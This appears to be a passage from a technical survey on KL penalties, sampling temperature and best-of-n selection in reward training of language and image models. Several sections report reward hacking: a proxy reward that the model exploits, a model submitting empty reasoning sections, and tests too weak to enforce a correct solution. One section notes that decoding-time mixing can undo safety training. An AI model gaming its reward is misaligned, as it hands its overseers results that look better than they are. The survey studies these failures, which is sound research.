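Some training schedules change the sampling temperature instead of β. The sampling temperature determines how varied the model's attempts are, and therefore which answers it can learn from.

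Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained reasoning models with GRPO and no KL penalty. Their scheduler tries to hold entropy at its initial level H₀ by updating the sampling temperature T after each step:

T_new = T·(1 + T·log(H₀/H) / (log V + log log V)),

where H is the current entropy and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens and T = 1, a halving of entropy raises the temperature by about 5%. The formula assumes that one token has most of the probability at each step and that all the others score about equally low.

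In the annealed version, the entropy target begins to fall after 60% of the training steps and ends at 90% of its initial value. Lower final values made training unstable. The sampling temperature keeps rising during this phase, but more slowly, so "annealing" here refers to the entropy.

The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four mathematics benchmarks, averaged over three training runs.

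| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, constant temperature of 1 | 51.2% | 79.8% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 49.7% | 78.4% |
| Scheduler | 51.4% | 81.8% |
| Scheduler with annealing | 51.9% | 80.7% |

Annealing slightly improved results for single attempts but reduced the benefit of making many attempts. On AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark, it did worse on both measures. Liao and colleagues suggest that narrowing the search helps on easy problems, where the model can already find a good approach, and hurts on hard ones.

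The baseline always used a temperature of 1, while the scheduler raised it throughout training, so a higher constant temperature, such as 1.1 or 1.2, might have given some of the same benefit. The NVIDIA researchers trained at 1.2 and found that a high sampling temperature delayed the fall in entropy but did not prevent it. This result supports raising the temperature during training rather than lowering it.

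### Tempering while an image forms

A program can also aim for the target distribution without further training, by steering a diffusion model as it removes noise from an image. The program runs several unfinished images, called particles, side by side. At each step it predicts the finished image from each particle and scores the prediction. It then copies promising particles and drops poor ones, in proportion to weights that depend on exp(r/β). With enough particles, the results follow p_β.

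With few particles, the weights can make the search fail. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) explains that unless the model already produces nearly the right distribution, the weights vary so much that a few particles crowd out the rest. This is especially harmful early in the process, because predictions made from a mostly noisy image are unreliable.

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, reduce the reward's influence at the start. At each step, the distribution that the particles should follow is proportional to

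p_t(x)·exp(w_t·r̂(x)/β),

where p_t is the diffusion model's own distribution at that noise level and r̂ is the score of the predicted image. The factor w_t rises from 0 to 1. The temperature of these intermediate targets is β/w_t, so it falls from infinity to β, and the final target is always p_β.

Suppose four particles have predicted rewards of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0, and β is 0.1. Weighting them by exp(r̂/β) gives the last one 99.7% of the total, so it would probably replace all the others. Multiplying the exponent by w_t = 0.05 reduces its share to 33%. Some copies of the other three then usually survive, and later predictions can show whether the last particle really has the highest reward. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) gives the same reason for the method, that it reduces the bias from inaccurate predictions at high noise levels.

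Kim and colleagues prove that tempering never raises their upper bound on the sampling error when there are many particles. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the theorem doesn't cover runs with four or eight particles, so the experiments matter more. The team generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a model of aesthetic quality as the reward, and checked the results with ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences. Without tempering, the images had low ImageReward scores even with 32 particles, a sign of over-optimisation. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for high scores on both measures. Tempered samples also stayed closer to the kinds of intermediate image that the diffusion model normally produces.

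This is the strongest evidence for annealing among these experiments. The tempered and untempered versions have the same final target distribution, so the improvement can't come from a better choice of final β. The improvement is also easy to explain, because tempering reduces the reward's influence most at the start, when the program has the least information about the reward.

Kim and colleagues compared a slow rise in w_t over 90 steps, a faster one over 30, and an adaptive version, and all three worked well. They recommend a slow rise with a tuned β. *VGAS* (2026) studies diffusion models that generate sequences of symbols. It found that the spread of the particles' relative scores changed by a factor of 3.7 to 27.7 during generation, so a constant temperature selects much more harshly at some steps than at others. Its method multiplies the temperature by the current spread, which keeps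 the strength of selection roughly even without a preset schedule.

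## Can the temperature be chosen after training?

Comparing ten values of β normally takes ten training runs. After training a model at one value, however, a developer can approximate the others by mixing that model's probabilities with those of the reference model. Drawing several outputs from the reference model and choosing among them by reward can have a similar effect without training the model at all. Both methods let a developer change the temperature from one request to the next.

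### Mixing a trained model with its reference

Suppose that training at temperature β has reached its target. Dividing the target by the reference leaves only the reward factor:

p_β(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

Raising this ratio to the power w turns exp(r/β) into exp(w·r/β), the reward factor for temperature β/w. Multiplying by the reference again gives

p_{β/w}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−w)·p_β(y)^w.

Liu, Guo and colleagues derived this result in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024). It doesn't require the reward. Setting w = 0 gives the reference, w = 1 gives the trained model, and w = 2 halves the temperature. For the three replies from the first section, the target at β = 1 is 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Squaring each of these and dividing by its reference probability gives 0.23, 0.60 and 0.89. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, the target at β = 0.5.

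If training missed its target, the error carries over to the mixture, shrinking as the mixture moves towards the reference and growing as it moves away. Take the earlier case of two equally good answers whose odds are 1:1 in the reference but 99:1 after training. In the mixture, the odds are about 10:1 at w = 0.5 and 9,800:1 at w = 2.

### One token at a time

Applying the formula to complete texts would require summing over every possible text. Liu and colleagues therefore mix the models one token at a time. Their method multiplies the trained model's next-token scores by w and the reference model's by 1 − w, adds them, and converts the result to probabilities.

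Mixing is only approximate, because the right probability for a token depends on how the text might continue. In the target at temperature β, a token's weight relative to the reference is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's continuations. Mixing raises that average to the power w, while the exact method averages exp(w·r/β). The two agree only when all the continuations have the same reward.

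Suppose the reference begins with X or Y equally often. X always leads to a reward of 1, while Y leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. At β = 1, the averages of exp(reward/β) are e ≈ 2.72 for X and (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19 for Y, so the trained model begins with Y 61% of the time. At β = 0.5, the averages are 7.39 and 27.8, so Y should come first 79% of the time. Token-level mixing instead squares 2.72 and 4.19, which puts Y first 70% of the time. With w above 1, it gives too little probability to tokens whose outcomes are uncertain, and with w below 1 it gives them too much.

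Liu and colleagues compared the mixtures with models retrained at each temperature. They trained a T5 model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1 and used mixing to approximate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. Mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, even with w above 1, and both sets of results showed that β = 0.1 was too high.

Very large values of w made text incoherent. In response to a request for help making a fake credit card, the chat model Zephyr-7B gave instructions at w = 0, warned against the idea at w = 1, and ran words together at w = 10. Another test used PaLM 2 to rewrite a list of arguments as prose. The output added claims that weren't in the list at w = 0.011, kept to the list at w = 2, and copied the arguments word for word with stray text at w = 5.

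Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the two networks' parameters avoids this but gave worse results. Liu and colleagues suggest using mixtures to find a promising β, then retraining at that value. Letting users set w would also let them undo safety training, as the credit-card example shows.

### Guidance strength in image generators

A diffusion model can use the same idea as it removes noise from an image. At each step, the network predicts how the noisy image should change. In *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) add the trained model's prediction, multiplied by w, to the reference model's, multiplied by 1 − w. They call w the guidance scale and show that it corresponds to a temperature of β/w. The correspondence is again approximate, because the method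 mixes distributions over noisy images instead of finished ones.

| Task | Reference (w = 0) | Trained model (w = 1) | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, colours and positions as requested | 64.4% | 93.2% | 94.4% (w = 1.4) |
| Accuracy of text within images | 54.3% | 88.6% | 93.0% (w = 2.8) |

While text accuracy improved, the images' aesthetic score fell from 5.40 for the reference to 5.20 for the trained model and 5.00 at w = 2.8. In a third task, where the reward was higher for images that are hard to compress, the compression ratio rose from 1.35 at w = 1 to 1.43 at w = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at w = 3. Lowering β can't reduce the target's mean reward, so this decline must come from the approximation or from a trained model that had not reached its target. Jin and colleagues point out that GRPO, which produced the models in the table, has a different optimum from p_β, so w isn't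 strictly a temperature for those models.

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar method with versions of the image generator SDXL trained at six coefficients from 500 to 10,000. These coefficients are on the scale of diffusion DPO, where values in the thousands are normal. When the mixture moved towards the reference, its average error was below 0.5% on each of three measures of image quality.

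That sounds more precise than it is, because the retrained models hardly differed from one another. On PickScore, a model of human preferences, those trained at coefficients from 1,000 to 10,000 all scored between 0.2308 and 0.2314. Mixing from the model trained at 2,000 predicted a score of 0.2296 for a coefficient of 1,000, but the model retrained at 1,000 scored 0.2314. That error is three times the width of the whole range. Mixing did correctly show that 500 was too low, but it couldn't rank the good values.

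Each SDXL training run took about 336 GPU-hours, so replacing ten runs with one saves 90% of the training compute. Since mixing is more accurate when moving toward the reference, the one run should use a coefficient near the low end of the range. Manujith and colleagues mixed a model that had over-optimised at a coefficient of 500, using w = 0.25, and recovered much of the look of the model trained at 2,000.

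### Best-of-n as a temperature

Best-of-n sampling, familiar from Gao and colleagues' experiments, keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs from the reference. Let u be an output's percentile by proxy reward among the reference's outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest of n independent percentiles has density

n·u^(n−1) = n·exp((n − 1)·log u).

Best-of-n therefore produces exactly the target distribution for the reward log u at inverse temperature n − 1. It depends only on how the proxy reward ranks outputs, so rescaling that reward has no effect.

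The table shows the results of best-of-n on the three replies in the version where C has the highest score but only B has true value. Best-of-n returns C with probability 1 − 0.95^n and A with probability 0.70^n.

| n | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the reference) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
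| 16 | 0.003 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| 64 | below 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 0.04 |

The true reward peaks at 0.62 when n = 6, well above the 0.40 that p_β reaches at its best temperature, and falls below the reference's from n = 28 onward. Nearly three quarters of sets of six replies contain no C, so selection at n = 6 mostly removes A without finding C. If C really were the best reply, its rarity would be a drawback.

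Soft best-of-n adds an explicit temperature, β, to best-of-n. It draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). If the four samples are A, A, B and C, ordinary best-of-4 returns C, while the soft version at β = 1 returns C 61% of the time, B 22% and A 17%. As n grows, the proportions in the sample approach those in the reference, so the output distribution approaches p_β, and its KL divergence from p_β shrinks in proportion to 1/n. No output can become more than n times as probable as it is in the reference, however low β is.

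### Drawing a random number of samples

Soft best-of-n has two settings to tune. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method with one, called best-of-Poisson. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, takes that many samples and keeps the best. The selected percentile then has density

(1 + μu)·exp(μ(u − 1)),

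which is close to the exponential form of a target distribution whose reward is u. Khalaf and colleagues compared the two at equal mean proxy reward. Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference was never more than 0.007 nats above the minimum possible.

The same calculation for ordinary best-of-n gives a largest gap of about 0.023 nats, at n = 3, so best-of-n is also nearly optimal. The main practical advantage of best-of-Poisson is that μ can be any positive number, while n must be a whole number. Both results assume that the reward is uniformly distributed. A developer can ensure this by replacing scores with percentiles, but each method then approximates the target for the percentile instead of the original score.

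### When is there only one turning point?

In earlier examples, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation strengthened. A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues limits how often the true reward can change direction. It covers methods with a single setting, such as n, where raising the setting always shifts probability towards outputs with higher proxy rewards. More precisely, the ratio of the new density to the old one must increase with the proxy reward, and so must the rate at which the log-density changes with the setting. Best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and p_β with falling β qualify, but soft best-of-n with a fixed n does not.

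The theorem shows that the mean of any bounded true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The theorem is false when stated this generally. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs in the bottom half by proxy reward, 0 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 1 from the 90th to the 99th, and 0 in the top 1%. Under best-of-n, the mean true reward is 0.59 at n = 1, 0.37 at n = 3, 0.71 at n = 25 and 0.37 at n = 100, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

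A narrower version does hold. Let v(u) be the average true reward of outputs at proxy percentile u. Integrating by parts, the mean true reward under best-of-n is v(1) − ∫v′(u)·u^n du, so it changes with n at the rate

∫ v′(u)·u^n·log(1/u) du.

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of v, and the weights move towards higher percentiles as n grows. If v rises up to some percentile and then falls, the sum can change from positive to negative only once. So if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy reward rises, there is at most one turning point. That is plausible when the proxy is reliable except among its highest scores, but a developer can't assume it.

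### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the turning point using outputs that have both a proxy reward and a true reward. It converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, estimates how fast the mean true reward changes with the setting, and searches for the value where that rate is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

∫ v(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0,

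and the algorithm rounds the solution to a whole number. For soft best-of-n, it looks for the β at which the true reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance within a set of samples, on average. HedgeTune needs only the scores, with no access to the model. Because the curve may have more than one turning point, it is sensible to plot the estimated true reward over the whole range of n as well.

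In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the highest-scoring summaries, where they reversed its ranking. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n for n of about 50 or more.

The second experiment used proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the true rewards for 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found a setting near the peak. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best choice was to ignore it and use the reference.

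The method's main drawback is that it needs true-reward data. AlpacaRM could score ten million replies cheaply, but human labels for that many would be expensive. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a single round of calibration with a stronger language model or a more expensive reward model as the judge, which makes the result only as good as that judge. Random sampling is also inefficient for finding a peak at large n. At n = 100, about 63% of the selected outputs come from the top 1% by proxy reward, but a random sample of 1,000 outputs includes only about ten from that top 1%. Labelling more of the highest-scoring outputs and correcting for the uneven sampling would make better use of a small budget.

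### Adjusting the reference as well as the reward

Wang and colleagues use a target proportional to π_ref(y)^a·exp(λ·r(y)) and tune both the reference exponent a and the reward weight λ on true rewards. An exponent above 1 sharpens the reference and one below 1 flattens it, while λ may be negative. HedgeTune corresponds roughly to fixing a at 1 and keeping λ at or above zero.

They first tested this on multiple-choice science questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. By itself, the model was right 63.4% of the time, or 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. They added an artificial proxy reward whose accuracy they could control, tuned the two settings on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. The combination generally did better than either the model or the proxy alone. When the proxy was right less than 40% of the time (40% is about chance on these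 questions), the best λ was negative, because a proxy that is wrong often enough still helps show which answer to avoid.

The method extends to several models, each with its own weight. For school mathematics problems, one of four small language models generated up to 200 answers per problem, and all four scored each answer by the probability they assigned to it. Wang and colleagues again tuned the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119 others. The third column below shows the results of choosing the answer with the highest weighted score. The last column shows the best result from an untuned score.

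| Model that wrote the answers | One answer | Tuned weights | Best untuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing among many answers, while tuning adds at most about three points. Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models, had the largest weight in every case. A single answer from it was more accurate than the best selection from any of the other three.

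Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues analyse a case with two possible answers and normally distributed scores. By their formula, four judges that are each right 69% of the time are together right 84% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 74% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

### One softness for safety and success?

A single temperature may not suit two goals at once. Khattar, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), using a simulated robot arm on 60 tasks, some of which involved avoiding human hands. At each decision, the control model proposed 75 short action sequences, and a simulator predicted their results and scored them for progress and safety. The researchers then added errors to the simulator, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres or making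 the arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task safely, followed by the share with any safety violation. The inverse temperatures are relative to the usual spread of the scores.

| Simulator error | Highest score | Soft choice |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% (λ = 16) |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% (λ = 8) |
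| Objects misplaced | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% (λ = 2) |

Without any selection, the figures were 43.8% and 10.3%. A moderately soft choice did better than always taking the highest score, but no single λ was best for both measures under every kind of error. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes. The standard error for safe completion is about 2 points, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

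Softness can't correct the error when the simulator wrongly predicts that an action is safe. With misplaced objects, Khattar and colleagues tried a rule that rejected every action with a predicted violation. The rule chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates, and at 161 when there were 75.

They also tuned the weights on safety and progress, following Wang and colleagues, and compared the results with a soft choice at λ = 16. With the tuned weights, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% and violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4% when the arm responded too strongly. When it responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. The tuning data for both of these errors came from only three tasks. With misplaced objects, the tuned weight on safety was zero, and both safe completions and violations increased.

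## Do current training recipes need the KL term?

Lambert describes current practice as a small fixed β or, in many reasoning recipes, no KL term. Few recipes still use the 2019 controller that adjusted β during training. Open-instruct, an open-source training library, sets β to 0.05 by default. *REBEL* (2024) used the same value for all five algorithms it compared on summarizing Reddit posts with a learned reward model.

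Recipes that rely on automatic checks often use much smaller values of β. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sets β to 0.001 for mathematics and programming. The NVIDIA researchers who reset their reference model during a long run used 0.0001. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 and Cursor's coding model Composer 2 among the large recipes that keep the KL term, and MiniMax-M1 and Magistral among the work that did better without it.

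Developers are dropping the KL term fastest when training agents, which use tools over many steps. Lambert quotes the developers of GLM-5 as removing it "to accelerate RL improvement". He also says that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model, but he doesn't explain why. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the practice extends to large models. TMax, a recipe for agents that type commands into a terminal, also has no KL term.

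| Recipe | Reward or task | β | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REBEL* | learned reward model | 0.05 | 2024 |
| NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | automatic checks | 0.0001, with resets | 2025 |
| open-instruct (default) | either kind of reward | 0.05 | 2026 |
| GLM-5 | agent tasks | none | February 2026 |
| TMax | automatic tests | none | June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | agent tasks | none | July 2026 |
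| Do and colleagues | automatic checks | 0.001 | November 2026 |

### What happened when developers removed it

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) rewarded only the final result of each task. Lambert, a co-author, says a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team settled on β = 0. He gives no figures for this comparison.

The team instead addressed the causes of collapse with higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, more attempts per task, and more reliable sandboxes for running commands. Runs had often collapsed after 300 steps, but after the team reduced noise from the infrastructure, training sometimes ran smoothly to 1,000. The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks. However, the reported scores come from whichever checkpoint did best on an easier version of the benchmark,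 so they don't show the damage from a late collapse, which a KL penalty would have limited.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports the opposite result. Training collapsed easily without the KL term, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests that the result may be specific to the task. As in the NVIDIA run at the same β, the benefit must come from how training proceeds, not from the target distribution.

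Even a small penalty lowers reward, perhaps because agent tasks are long. If the penalty is summed over tokens, a drift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over 30,000 tokens. This subtracts 0.3 from a reward of 1 at β = 0.01, but only 0.003 at β = 0.0001.

### What a β of zero leaves open

Dymetman points out that when β = 0, the objective does not include the original model, so if an automatic check provides the reward, every distribution over correct answers is optimal. The starting point, the optimiser and when training stops determine which of these distributions a developer gets.

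In the earlier example with two correct answers, ordinary gradient ascent raised the odds between them from 2:1 to 14:1 by the time wrong answers had fallen to 1%. A natural-gradient method, which measures the size of its steps by KL divergence, behaves differently. It changes each log-probability at the rate r(y) − E[r], which is also how the target changes as λ rises. After training for a time t, the model is

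π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(t·r(y)),

the target for β = 1/t. The odds stay at 2:1 throughout, and stopping at t = 5 has the same effect as training to the optimum at β = 0.2. With this optimiser, the stopping time is an inverse temperature. Other optimisers leave this path, so early stopping limits how far they go but doesn't determine where they end up.

A recipe can also approach zero temperature even if it penalises every step. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses "Kimi-style" objectives, which are built around the current model at each iteration. The inverse temperatures of successive rounds add up, so the pull towards the original model fades even if the coefficient never changes. The paper also shows that these objectives are generally biased, so a round's actual target may differ slightly from the intended one.

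### Staying near the reference without a penalty

A model trained without a KL term may still stay fairly close to its starting point. *Regularization*, a chapter of Lambert's book on post-training, describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates a fixed set of answers. The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted how much the model forgot of older tasks (R² = 0.96). When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning led to less divergence and less forgetting.

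RL's Razor is the principle that on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current outputs, favours solutions to a new task that are close to the original model. In the paper's experiments, the on-policy data accounted for the whole difference, and pushing down the probability of wrong answers had no discernible effect.

Imitating someone else's answers can move a model much further from the reference than training on the reference's own correct answers. As a rough calculation, if the reference solves a problem once in 16 attempts, keeping only its correct answers requires a KL divergence of log 16 ≈ 2.8 nats. Now suppose we train the model to imitate a 200-token answer written by someone else, and the reference gives each token a probability of 0.4. Producing that exact answer half the time requires about 90 nats. Reinforcement learning would almost never sample the answer,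 so it would not move the model toward it.

Supervised fine-tuning can sharply reduce a model's accuracy on tasks it wasn't trained on. In a navigation experiment by Chu and co-workers, which Lambert also describes, models learned to follow compass directions and were then tested on relative directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the relative directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

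This evidence gives only limited support for dropping the KL term. "Close" here means closer than supervised fine-tuning, and the experiments measured forgetting of other tasks, not variety on the trained one. The earlier theorem prover, trained at β = 0, solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than its reference did. Lambert's theoretical explanation also requires β to be positive, because it rewrites reward training as minimising a divergence from the target. Without that explanation, RL's Razor is an empirical tendency at β = 0. Lambert shows one 7-billion-parameter run without a penalty in which the reward kept climbing for about a million episodes while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. He considers this healthy, but nothing in the objective kept the divergence from rising further.

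### Drift from the sampler

Recipes without a KL penalty often limit a different kind of drift, between the program that generates answers and the one that updates the model. In large training runs, these programs are separate. The generating program may use a version of the model that is several updates old, and the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. These differences matter more in longer tasks. Lambert reports that instability in TMax increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below five.

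Ivison and colleagues used DPPO, which leaves a token out of the update if |p − q| exceeds a threshold, where p is the probability the sampler gave the token and q is the probability the trainer gives it. A rare token whose probability goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003 passes easily, although the ratio q/p is 3. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 for a common token is a much larger change by this measure, although the ratio is closer to 1, at 0.67. Lambert notes that GLM-5 and Kimi have similar rules.

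The idea of limiting each update is older than reward training for language models. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) tested a KL penalty relative to the model before the current update, but clipping the probability ratio worked better. The penalty's coefficient was doubled when the divergence was more than 1.5 times its target and halved when the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5.

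A limit on each update doesn't limit how far the model can move from the reference in total. In the example of three replies, a model that nearly always gives C is 3.0 nats from the reference. If each update may move the model by only 0.0001 nats, it can still reach that distance in about 200 updates. Limits on sampler drift keep updates based on suitable data, but they don't preserve the reference model's knowledge or variety.

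### Task reward against sharpening

Reward training might improve a model only by making it more confident in answers it already favours. Mittal and colleagues tested this by training the same models either with a reward for correct answers or with distribution sharpening, which uses the original model's log-probability of the whole answer as the reward. They also varied β when rewarding correct answers, which makes the study a useful test of the KL term.

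The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved competition problems in one attempt at the end of training.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 27.6% | 9.4% |
| Sharpening, β = 0 | 12.0% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Task reward, β = 0.01 | 36.9% | 29.3% | 12.1% |
| Task reward, β = 0.0001 | 45.3% | 35.8% | 16.0% |
| Task reward, β = 0 | 40.9% | 32.2% | 16.6% |

The task reward clearly did something that sharpening could not. Sharpening helped at first, reaching 35.4% on AIME 2024 at its best checkpoint, but performance then fell while the training reward kept rising. Mittal and colleagues attribute the drop to answer length. Every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability, so the most probable answers are very short. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on answers of fixed length, sharpening ended at 60.0% on a set of 500 school-competition problems, instead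 of 19.6%.

The results for β are less clear. Mittal and colleagues conclude that relying more on the task reward improves performance, and β = 0.01 was worse than the smaller values. But β = 0.0001 beat β = 0 on two of the three benchmarks, though the gap on AIME 2024 was little more than one problem out of 30. For two 3-billion-parameter models tested on the 500 problems, β = 0 and β = 0.0001 gave nearly the same results. These experiments give no reason to prefer exactly zero to a very small penalty.

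The 4-billion-parameter model also kept its coverage without the KL penalty. The share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 45.6% before training to 66.7% with β = 0 and 71.1% with β = 0.0001. The theorem prover's losses appeared only with many more attempts, so a 16-attempt test could miss similar losses in this model.

### Regret at zero temperature

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues on theoretical grounds for judging training by its best reply. "Greedy" training here fits a reward model to people's choices and optimises it with a KL penalty, without deliberately exploring uncertain replies. Temperature-zero regret is the true reward lost by always picking the reply that the fitted reward model ranks first.

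Kang proves that the temperature-zero regret shrinks at least as fast as e^(−cn), for some constant c, given n comparisons of replies from the reference model. The earlier bound for recovering the whole target distribution shrinks only like 1/n. When a model keeps collecting new comparisons, its total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed limit over any number of rounds, whereas the earlier bound for the target distribution grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

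The proof assumes a minimum gap in reward between the best reply and every other reply. Once the errors in the fitted rewards are smaller than half that gap, the top-ranked reply is the best one and the regret is exactly zero. The target distribution's probabilities, however, change with every small correction to the rewards. In a simulation with six possible replies and a gap of at least 0.27, regret was close to zero well before round 100 for β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

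This argument supports picking the top-ranked reply after training, not training at β = 0. The model that collects the comparisons always has a positive β, and the guarantee for continued collection depends on it. With pairwise choices and rewards between −1 and 1, halving β from 1 to 0.5 weakens Kang's bound by a factor of at least e⁸ ≈ 3,000, because the model might rarely produce the replies that need to be compared. The simulation shows no such deterioration, so the bound is probably very conservative. Kang also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, in which case enough data removes every error, including the systematic ones that cause over-optimisation.

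### When β is too small for the algorithm

Some algorithms cannot use β = 0 at all. The method of Do and colleagues minimises

(β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − A(y))² / (2β),

where the advantage A(y) is roughly how much better an answer scored than other answers to the same question. The loss is lowest when the answer's log-probability has changed by A/β. If A is 0.5 and β is 0.001, that is 500 nats. But an answer with a reference log-probability of −200 can gain at most 200 nats, so training starts with a goal it cannot reach. Lowering β moves the goal further away.

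At β = 0.001, Do and colleagues' method averaged 43.2% on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 40.2% for GRPO at the same β. They did not vary β, so the result is evidence for their method but not for this choice of β.

A related method, trajectory Bellman residual minimisation (TBRM), also puts the reward divided by β inside a squared error. In an October 2026 sweep, a model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained with TBRM on an arithmetic puzzle. It collapsed when β was too small, and its learning stalled when β was too large. The recommended β is 0.001 in one place and 0.01–0.02 in another, so the sweep doesn't show how small β must be to cause collapse. Do and colleagues found that TBRM collapsed on every base model they tried except Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whatever the settings. TBRM may therefore be fragile, and a β that is too small for it may be harmless in GRPO.

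### From automatic checks to learned rewards

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the usual reason for keeping the penalty with a learned reward model is that the trained model may exploit the reward model's errors. Automatic checks make errors too, but a 0/1 reward limits the effect of those errors on the target. Suppose the reference gives a correct answer 2% of the time and a wrong answer that passes the check 4% of the time. Lowering β raises the share of correct answers towards 33% and the share of wrong answers that pass towards 67%. Most answers are still wrong, but the share of correct answers never falls.

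For a single prompt with a 0/1 reward, each reduction in β improves the target if outputs that pass are more often good than outputs that fail. Lowering β shifts probability towards the outputs that pass without changing the mix of good and bad among them. A learned reward model gives graded scores, so a low β can favour the most overrated answers.

A KL term can't fix a weak correctness check. Ivison and colleagues had a language model review their terminal tasks before correcting them. It flagged 76.4% for having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for leaking the answer. Training on the corrected tasks raised the score on the easier benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model learned to submit answers with empty reasoning sections. When the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs contained more empty sections.

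The evidence for dropping the KL term comes almost entirely from training in which automatic checks supply the reward. In the closest test with learned rewards, by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty improved true quality little beyond what early stopping achieved. A developer using a learned reward model could therefore drop the term too, but would then need to measure true quality to decide when to stop training.
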